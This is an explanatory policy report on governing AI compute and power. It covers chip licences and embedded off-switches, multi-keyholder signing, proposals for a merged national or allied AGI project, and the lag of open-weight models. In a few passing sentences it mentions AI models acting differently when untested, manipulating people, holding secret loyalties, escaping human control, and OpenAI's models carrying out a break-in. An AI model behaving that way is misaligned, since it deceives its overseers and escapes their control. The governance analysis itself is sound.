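*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early detailed proposal. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of untracked ones. The plan left consumer devices alone and kept developers' models and data confidential. It could catch someone who had broken a rule, but it would not have stopped the chips from working during the violation.

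*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a way to make AI chips stop working without a valid licence. A regulator would issue each licence as a small file that named one chip and allowed it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in about eight days. A manufacturer could add this system to some existing chips with a software update, but a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it.

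A later design makes that much harder by putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Each block does an essential job, such as directing data to the right place, and checks for permission independently. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out how a block would work:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a long random number.
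2. The chip's owner sends the number to whoever grants permission, for example a regulator.
3. If the regulator agrees, it signs a licence for that number with a private key, a secret code that never goes onto the chip.
4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. It also checks that the licence is for the number it just generated, so an old licence or one for another block won't work.
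5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job. The chip can't compute properly until a new licence arrives.

The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. The design doesn't rely on a "stop" signal from the regulator, because a smuggler could block one by disconnecting the chip from the internet. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

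Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more selective control, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can monitor all data going in and out. This processor could let ordinary work through but require a licence for a very large training run. It could also apply one fixed rule to everybody, such as a limit on the size of any run. A fixed rule is much harder than a licence to use against a particular company, because whoever sets the limit has to apply it to their allies too.

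### The power not to sign

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, uses chips that run on one-week licences signed by the Commerce Department. An official wants Larkfield to drop its limits on military use of its models. If the department doesn't sign the next licence, Larkfield's chips stop within days, and the official doesn't have to issue an order or give a reason.

In June 2026 Anthropic could have kept its models running and fought Commerce's export letter in court, though it would have risked heavy penalties. Larkfield wouldn't have that choice, because its business would stand idle while it tried to persuade a judge to order a signature. A chip licence is therefore more powerful than an ordinary one, even if the statutes are worded the same way.

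A government could use the same signature for purposes unrelated to AI safety. It might withhold the signature from a newspaper that analyses leaked documents or from an ally in a trade dispute, or reserve large training runs for a project it favours. Howard's 2023 warning about surveillance built into chips also applies, because an official who demands a reason for each licence gets a detailed record of who is computing what.

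Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that nobody will build it unless major governments decide AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, in which case those governments will impose some kind of control anyway. That is probably true, but the kind of control still matters, because an official can refuse a thousand licences as easily as one, while inspectors can visit only a limited number of data centres.

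Two designs could limit the power of whoever holds the keys. In the first, chips would always allow some basic work without a licence, such as small computations or the use of models already judged safe. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. It would protect a university department or a hospital, but not a developer trying to train a new frontier model. In the second, chips could prove what computations they had run but couldn't block any. This would give a government no new way to shut anyone down, but it would also leave a stolen chip fully usable.

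A software update could undo either promise. Ideally the chip would reject any update that gave officials more power than the original rules allowed, but Petrie and colleagues think this most likely won't be feasible in early versions. A buyer therefore needs to know who can change the rules, as well as what the rules currently allow.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. There is a good security argument for this, since a hacker or a foreign intelligence service may be able to take over a control that a government can use remotely. Some critics of the Chip Security Act compare it to the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. The government abandoned the Clipper chip after a fierce backlash.

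Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. Foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can switch off, and tighter controls leave it with fewer customers. The Business Times reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove an earlier export measure from the defence bill. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal. The security argument could still be right, but Nvidia's commercial interest is a reason to seek evidence from outside the chip industry.

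Supporters of the act reply that a location check isn't a kill switch. The advocacy page describes software that the chip's owner would control and that couldn't slow the chip down or see what it was computing. The results would go to the company, which would tell the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

That seems a good answer for location checks. The industry's other complaint, that the checks might not work, is also weaker than it was. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, though they never put that in writing.

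The reply doesn't work for operating licences, which are kill switches by design. Petrie's design does reduce the danger from hackers, because the chip contains no secret for them to extract, and someone who stole the regulator's private key could unlock chips but not stop them. To stop them, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or cut off communication for longer than a licence lasts. Backups in several places would help against both. None of this protects users from the regulator that lawfully holds the key.

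Nvidia already has some of this power, because it decides which firmware (built-in software) its customers' chips will run. According to Petrie's 2024 paper, an H100 checks that its firmware is authentic before it starts. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Control through firmware is weaker than a weekly licence, because owners can often decline an update.

### Three signatures out of five

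Several bodies could share control of the chips. For example, five keyholders could each have their own key, and a chip would accept a licence only if at least three of them had signed it. Petrie (2024) suggests an arrangement like this, partly to protect against theft. It would also protect against a dishonest keyholder.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given keyholder is corrupt, and that one keyholder's corruption makes another's no more likely. With a single keyholder, the chance of misuse is 10%. With five, misuse requires at least three to be corrupt:

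- Exactly three: 10 possible groups × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- Exactly four: 5 possible groups × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is 0.00856, or about 0.86%, which is less than a tenth of the original risk.

Keyholders can also be unavailable because of illness, a lost key or a broken connection. If each is unavailable with probability 0.1, independently, a needed licence fails when at least three are missing, which also has a probability of 0.86%. Requiring a different number of signatures improves one figure at the expense of the other:

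| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt keyholders can approve something | Chance that absences block a needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If a licence required signatures from all five keyholders, any one of them could shut down any user by refusing to sign. If it required only three, blocking it would take three refusals.

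A chip responds the same way whether a keyholder refuses out of malice or is absent. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing and a separate 10% chance of being away, about 5% of deserving applications will fail. Even if absence were the only problem, a user who needed a new licence every week would have a 36% chance of failing to get at least one in a year. Longer licences would prevent most of these interruptions, but they would also let a dangerous user keep using the chips for longer.

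### Keyholders who answer to the same person

These figures hold only if the keyholders are independent. If one president appoints all five and can fire them at will, presidential pressure may corrupt them all at once. If there is a 10% chance of that, the chance of misuse is at least 10%, just as with a single keyholder.

Even partial dependence among keyholders can remove much of the benefit of having several. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone successfully pressures all five at once, and that separate risks raise each keyholder's total chance of corruption to 10%. The chance of misuse is then about 5.1%, six times the figure for independent keyholders. Examining the keyholders one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each has a 10% chance of corruption in both cases.

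Adding two outsiders to a group of five isn't enough either if the other three answer to the same minister, because those three can approve anything on their own. A better group might include an agency, a court-appointed officer, a body that answers to the legislature and two organisations in other countries, as long as none could dismiss another or cut its funding. Each would also need its own technical staff, because a keyholder who always follows the lead agency's advice provides no independent check. They should also use different brands of secure storage, since a flaw in a shared brand could expose all five keys.

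Governments could also share control internationally. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests accepting a licence signed by any one of several major states, so a user would lose access only if all of them refused. That protects users well, but it can't restrain a state that wants to license its own dangerous project. The paper would require all or most of the participating states to sign any change to the rules. It warns that a state with a veto might secretly find a way around the restrictions and then refuse to sign the fix, leaving everyone else bound by rules that it could ignore.

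### What exists and what could fail

Engineers have already built several parts of these controls. Current AI chips can check their software and prove facts about their configuration to a distant computer. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, notes that developers have also demonstrated location checks based on signal delay on H100s.

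The off-switch with thousands of security blocks and the sealed case with its supervising processor are still only designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the sealed case "conceptual". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but they expect the physical security and the software to take several years. Most chips already in data centres would lack these features unless their owners had them altered.

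Attackers with physical access remain a problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as open questions how secure the existing protected areas on AI chips are and how well existing defences against tampering work. The 2025 designs are meant to address these questions, but nobody can know how well they do so until skilled attackers have spent time trying to break them on real chips.

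A spy could also tamper with chips in the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests testing one in every thousand chips, chosen at random. If a spy had altered 1,000 chips, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63%, assuming the tests could detect the change. That would deter many attackers, but perhaps not a government with a lot to gain.

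The signatures themselves could fail. Petrie's main design uses a common form of cryptography that a future quantum computer might break, and the manufacturer can't replace a key that is part of the circuit. Petrie therefore recommends using a mix of methods on each chip, including some that resist quantum computers. That advice looks sound given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography in 2026.

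A chip can enforce a limit on computation without information about its owner, but even a perfectly secure chip can't detect whether the owner is looking for software flaws to repair or to exploit. To stop misuse, a regulator would need evidence from outside the chip and the discretion to refuse particular users, and that discretion is the part of the system most open to abuse.

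## A single national or allied AI project

A government that doubts it can supervise several AI developers could merge them. One heavily guarded project would train all the most powerful models, for one country or a group of allies. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI.

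As of December 2026, the leading American companies still develop their models separately. The government might not have to buy them to merge their work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The act could let the government direct chips to the project and make companies accept its contracts, so that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

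### The case for one project

Competing companies have a reason to skimp on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without losing customers to a rival. A government worried about a dangerous model would also have only one training run to stop.

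A merged project might also protect its weights better. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that in 2024 no AI company met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The highest levels, meant to stop foreign states, could require intrusive staff vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones. Few companies would accept these measures unless their competitors had to as well.

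*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security. It concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging the projects would probably be harmful.

### Racing

A merger would end competition between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still race each other. How much this improves safety depends on the alternative. Regulation could also slow the companies down, for example through the compulsory wait that Amodei proposed. Forethought notes that competition also has some good effects, since it leads companies to examine their rivals' models, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers often can't, though, because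 a hospital, for example, may notice a model's mistakes but not that it behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead. Pooling their chips might add four months, which the project could spend on safety before its most dangerous step. But if China merged its own developers in response and gained six months, the American lead would shrink to six months. Bureaucracy might also slow the project, as might a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most AI chips come from.

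Even a longer lead helps only if the project uses it to slow down. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find a pause politically difficult. The lead may be short anyway, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 showed in July.

### Concentration of power

The effect on power is much clearer. A merged project would have more chips, money and staff than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice misconduct. Hugging Face could expose the July break-in by OpenAI's models because it was capable and didn't answer to OpenAI.

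Access to the best models would probably get worse as well. Companies sell good models cheaply and quickly because a competitor will if they don't, whereas a sole developer could keep its best model for itself. Forethought also expects a single project to be closer to the US government, partly because one president can't closely direct five companies but might direct one project. It thinks a single project would also make coups easier and secret loyalties in AI systems harder to detect.

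How much power a merger adds depends on how concentrated the industry would become without one. Training costs could leave very few companies at the frontier. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a single training run might cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade. But high costs don't necessarily produce a monopoly. If building AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $300 billion, two developers could each build it, split the market evenly, and still make a profit of $50 billion each.

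### Theft

A single project has fewer security systems for a thief to attack than several separate companies do, and more money to defend them. It would also be a more attractive target, and a foreign government might attack early, before the defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with an organisation's size, because every employee and building is a possible way in. If merging the companies led to much faster growth, the project could end up with more weak points than the companies would have had in total if they had stayed separate.

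Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try. The US government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. Like a merger, that would be expensive and unpopular with staff.

### A check that rivals need

Forethought reaches its verdict because a single project would almost certainly concentrate power, while the gains in safety might be small or available by other means. It concedes it could be wrong if the government can't secure several companies, if regulation fails to slow them, or if China responds less than expected. The verdict also depends on the likelihood of a catastrophe. Its authors put the chance of a catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might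 accept much more concentration of power for a modest reduction in that risk.

Their main institutional argument is that checks on the project may not last. A law could require the project to sell access through many companies, publish its risk assessments and stay out of political lobbying. But these rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", which makes them easier to abandon.

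Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, and two rivals sell AI to hospitals. If Larkfield withdraws its best model, the hospitals buy from a rival, and Larkfield loses money it needs to train the next one, without anyone having to enforce a rule. Now suppose the three have merged into a single project under a law that guarantees hospitals access. If the project stops selling and cites national security, the hospitals have no other supplier, and the project can run on public funds. Officials must then enforce the law against the organisation with the most capable AI in the country, and they may work for the government that benefits.

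This argument is convincing on access, but competition also depends on policy, as the June export letter showed. Rivals can also weaken a company's check on the government, since the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers when Anthropic kept its two limits. But Anthropic could refuse, sue and stay in business, which a division of a government project couldn't do. The government might need only a memo to change a rule inside one project, but it would need a series of public acts to eliminate several companies.

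One way to keep some competition is to limit what the merged project does. Forethought suggests it could handle only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Hospitals would again have a choice of supplier, but the suppliers would all depend on the same project.

### A national project with a safety board

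Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to merge the companies, but draws on interviews with experts to propose seven "safety features" that could make a US government project less dangerous. They are channels for reporting dangers, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, auditors and risk monitors, a geopolitics division, research on verifying international agreements, and a plan for using AI in the project's own research.

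Congress would create the board and fill it with technical experts under civilian leadership. The project's engineers would have to present a safety case before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to more systems or data. At each point, a supermajority of the board would have to agree to continue.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately through a designated colleague, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

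The proposed model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. If a supermajority means four out of five, the president's party couldn't approve a risky step alone.

Auditors with technical expertise, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its rules. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that this wasn't left to the people who wanted to continue. Staff could take a safety dispute to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having someone else represent them.

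These features deal much better with accidents than with abuse. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, but the government would still make strategic decisions about its use. A model that reliably did what officials wanted could pass every checkpoint and then help them spy on their opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse says the concentration of power deserves serious consideration but leaves it outside the scope of the design.

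### Allies with a voice but no vote

Belfield proposes including private companies and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea in the project. The partnership would resemble the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get different levels of access. The US government would decide after notifying or consulting the others. Belfield expects Washington to reject formal voting because it could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted.

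People in member countries could use the models online, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the models and sell access. An international agency could inspect the licence holders, as inspectors now check that nuclear power stations don't divert fuel. Congress and the courts would provide further oversight.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements and depend partly on the assumption that several democratic governments would restrain each other. Belfield also accepts that an allied project would concentrate power further, from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one, because chipmakers might eventually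 sell their newest chips only to it.

Allies could object to a decision or leave, but leaving might hurt them more than it hurt the United States. The data centres would be on American soil, American agencies would run their security, and a country that left might be unable to buy the chips to start again. Allies would have more influence before they joined, when the Netherlands could still withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. For example, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

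### An Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, gave allies votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. On matters such as budgets and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so Europe couldn't block those decisions forever.

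The first agreement was temporary. The next, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took day-to-day management away from an American company. Power became more dispersed, partly because the United States had accepted in advance that it would have to renegotiate.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model and tentatively supports such a project. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would have 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models independently, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

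A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including when to release a model and what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The second condition is the main check on US control. Companies would get no votes, so if they bought the entire 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 percentage points, giving it 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. It would still need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four could block it. But the plain-English treaty attached to the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes, so under that text the United States could make even the major decisions alone.

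The proposal also includes physical checks. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would split its encrypted weights among the founders, and decrypting them would take the consent of two-thirds. These checks are stronger than a promise to consult, but they would be weakest once a model was running, because the founders would already have decrypted the weights and a government that seized a data centre might disconnect the switch.

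Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10^27 operations. Countries outside it that accepted the limit would get cheap but restricted access to the models and a share of the profits. Those that refused would lose AI-related trade. These terms differ greatly from Intelsat's. Intelsat eventually faced competition from regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. An AGI project that banned its rivals might never face similar pressure.

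Another weakness is that the draft treaty delays renegotiation until 2045 or five years after the development of AGI, whichever comes first. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, but if AGI made the leading country much stronger, its partners might have little to bargain with five years later.

| Decision | National project with a safety board | Belfield's allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
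|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train | The project, with the board's approval | The partnership, eventually perhaps alone | The project, and others with its permission |
| Who holds the weights | The project | The partnership, and perhaps licensed bodies in member countries | The founders, each with an encrypted part |
| Who may release | Left open; the board approves internal use | The US government, after consulting allies | Two-thirds of votes and of founders |
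| Who gets access | Left open | Users in member countries | Members, and countries that accept the training limit |
| Who can overrule | The board, on safety; the president, to order a halt | Congress and courts; allies can object or leave | Founders, through their votes and shutdown switches |

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already had one agency both promote and regulate a dangerous technology. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members, to take over nuclear technology from the army. A 1954 law let companies build their own reactors and directed the commission to encourage the new industry as well as license it.

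Two years later a company applied to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's panel of safety experts found too little information to be sure that the reactor would be safe there. The commission at first kept the panel's report from the public and allowed construction to begin. One of the five commissioners told Congress about the warning, and in 1957 Congress required the panel to publish its reports on such applications. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

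In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety at civilian power stations, and another agency took over research and weapons. Separating these jobs did not make the regulator fully independent of the president. President Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

The government's own weapons plants stayed outside the new regulator's control. They got a dedicated outside safety board only after a 1988 law, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Energy Department must answer the board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. A merged AI project would resemble those plants more than the power stations, because the government would supervise itself.

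Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and the analogy with the Atomic Energy Commission does fail in important ways. The government built nuclear technology from the start, so it had no competing companies to merge. Inspectors can weigh uranium but can't be sure that nobody has copied a file. Reactors had to compete with coal and gas, whereas customers of a sole AGI project might have no substitute. It took 28 years to break up the commission, which is far too slow for AI. Most of these differences make a single AI project harder to supervise than the commission was.

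### What governments did in 2026

The US government moved towards joint research in 2026, but not towards a merger. The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, applies AI to science. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing. The mission had chosen 297 projects in its first year as of October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

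Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others are providing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. The companies contribute to this shared programme but still compete to build models. The mission could still give the government more influence over science if it drew money away from other research. Its head, Darío Gil, disputes reports that it is drawing money away, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

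Some commentators wanted the government to go much further. In October, Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs shouldn't control such a dangerous technology. Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for compulsory tests of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. These measures would let governments supervise several developers together without merging them.

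Europe came closest to a joint project. On 2 December Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says the initiative will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory. The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and says work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

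EFAI would add a developer instead of merging the existing ones, so it should disperse power if it succeeds. Its budget is small for a new developer. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the computing cluster for a coming generation of models would cost $10 billion or more, though EFAI will also be able to use public computers. EFAI could still strengthen Europe's position in talks about an American-led project. In the 1960s European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but realised that they didn't have the technology. Germany and the Netherlands, both on Forethought's list of founders, would now have at least the beginnings of an alternative.

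## Open release of model weights

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to disperse control of AI, because once thousands of people have copied the file, neither the developer nor a regulator can get it back. In 2023, Howard preferred this remedy to licensing. By late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three to seven months on most measurements.

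### What a download gives people

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, publishes the weights of its model Heron.

| Decision | While Heron is closed | After Larkfield publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who may train | Any company with the money and chips | No change, though anyone can now adapt Heron |
| Who holds the weights | Larkfield | Anyone who downloads them |
| Who may release | Larkfield | Larkfield decides once; after that anyone can pass on copies or altered versions |
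| Who gets access | Customers Larkfield accepts | Anyone who owns enough chips or can rent them |
| Who can overrule | Larkfield can withdraw Heron, and a government can order it to | Nobody can recall the copies; governments can still punish misuse |

A hospital that ran Heron on its own computers could keep using it despite an order like the June export letter, which cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says users of open-weight models can also keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it not to change.

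Open release does much less to disperse control over training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Outsiders could alter those models but couldn't reproduce their training.

The largest models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Compression reduces the number of chips needed, and people can rent them, but renting gives a cloud company some control over their access. Publishing weights also doesn't change how computing power is distributed between countries. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the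 world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Smaller models spread more widely. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

### How far behind open models were

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open and closed models on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on 3 December with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

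Epoch AI has a general index and a separate one for cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model on the cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

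| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, best open model | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, including simulated attacks | 4–7 months |

The lag probably looks shorter on tests that developers can see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from after January 2025, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

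Long tasks also reveal differences between models that look similar on short ones. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, according to NIST, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better on newer simulations. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with a closed model from June. Moonshot published the weights in November, which suggests a lag of about five months.

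### What a few months are worth

The same lag in months leaves open models further behind in capability when models improve faster. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. Closed models were doubling that length every 5.5 months and open models were 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to 2.2 months and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks four times as long.

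Mozilla also estimates that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. At that rate the gap would close within a year, but there is little other evidence that it is closing. Epoch AI estimated the average general lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

Whether the lag concentrates power depends on what people use the model for. A clinic that wants help with its records only needs a model that is good enough, and after four months it can get one without anyone's permission. A trading firm or an intelligence agency competes with others, so it may gain a lot from being slightly ahead. AI developers gain the most, because they can use their newest models to build the next ones.

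These measurements also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company's staff use a model for two months before customers get it, people who depend on an open model 93 days behind the public frontier are about five months behind the staff. The Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the public got Fable 5.

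Open developers may need the closed companies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the allegation is true, some of the apparent competition depends on access that the closed companies could restrict.

### Why a small budget might catch up

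*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that spending more on computation will eventually bring little advantage, even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially. It starts from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. If C is the number of operations in training, then:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation can reduce the loss below 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. More computation shrinks only the part of the loss above 1.7, and ten times as much cuts that part by about 30%. A tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by about 0.26 when that part is 0.85, but by only 0.03 when it is 0.10.

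The paper imagines a small developer who always spends $1,000 on training, and a large one who starts with $1,000 but spends about 3.57 times as much each year. Better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. The small developer's effective computation therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the large developer's about 14-fold. If C₀ is what $1,000 bought at the start, about 10^20 operations, the gap between their losses after t years is:

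gap = 1070 × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

| Years | Large developer's budget | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | About $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | About $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | About $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. By year ten the large developer is spending 336,000 times as much as the small one, but it is so close to the floor that it can barely improve further, while the small developer is still improving.

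People who only want to run a model catch up sooner than people who want to train one. The paper estimates that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price grows ninefold a year. Open weights matter a great deal here because someone who can download a finished model doesn't have to pay for training.

If the argument is right, money alone won't keep a few companies ahead forever. A limit on training computation, like the threshold in the 2023 licensing proposal, would also weaken over time. The paper suggests that governments would need to do much more monitoring or regulate something else, such as data or algorithms.

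Some of its assumptions look doubtful in 2026. For example, it assumes that both developers have the same algorithms, but leading companies keep many of theirs secret. If the small developer got better chips but no better algorithms, the gap after ten years would be about 0.49 instead of 0.09. Publishing research may therefore matter as much to the spread of power as publishing weights.

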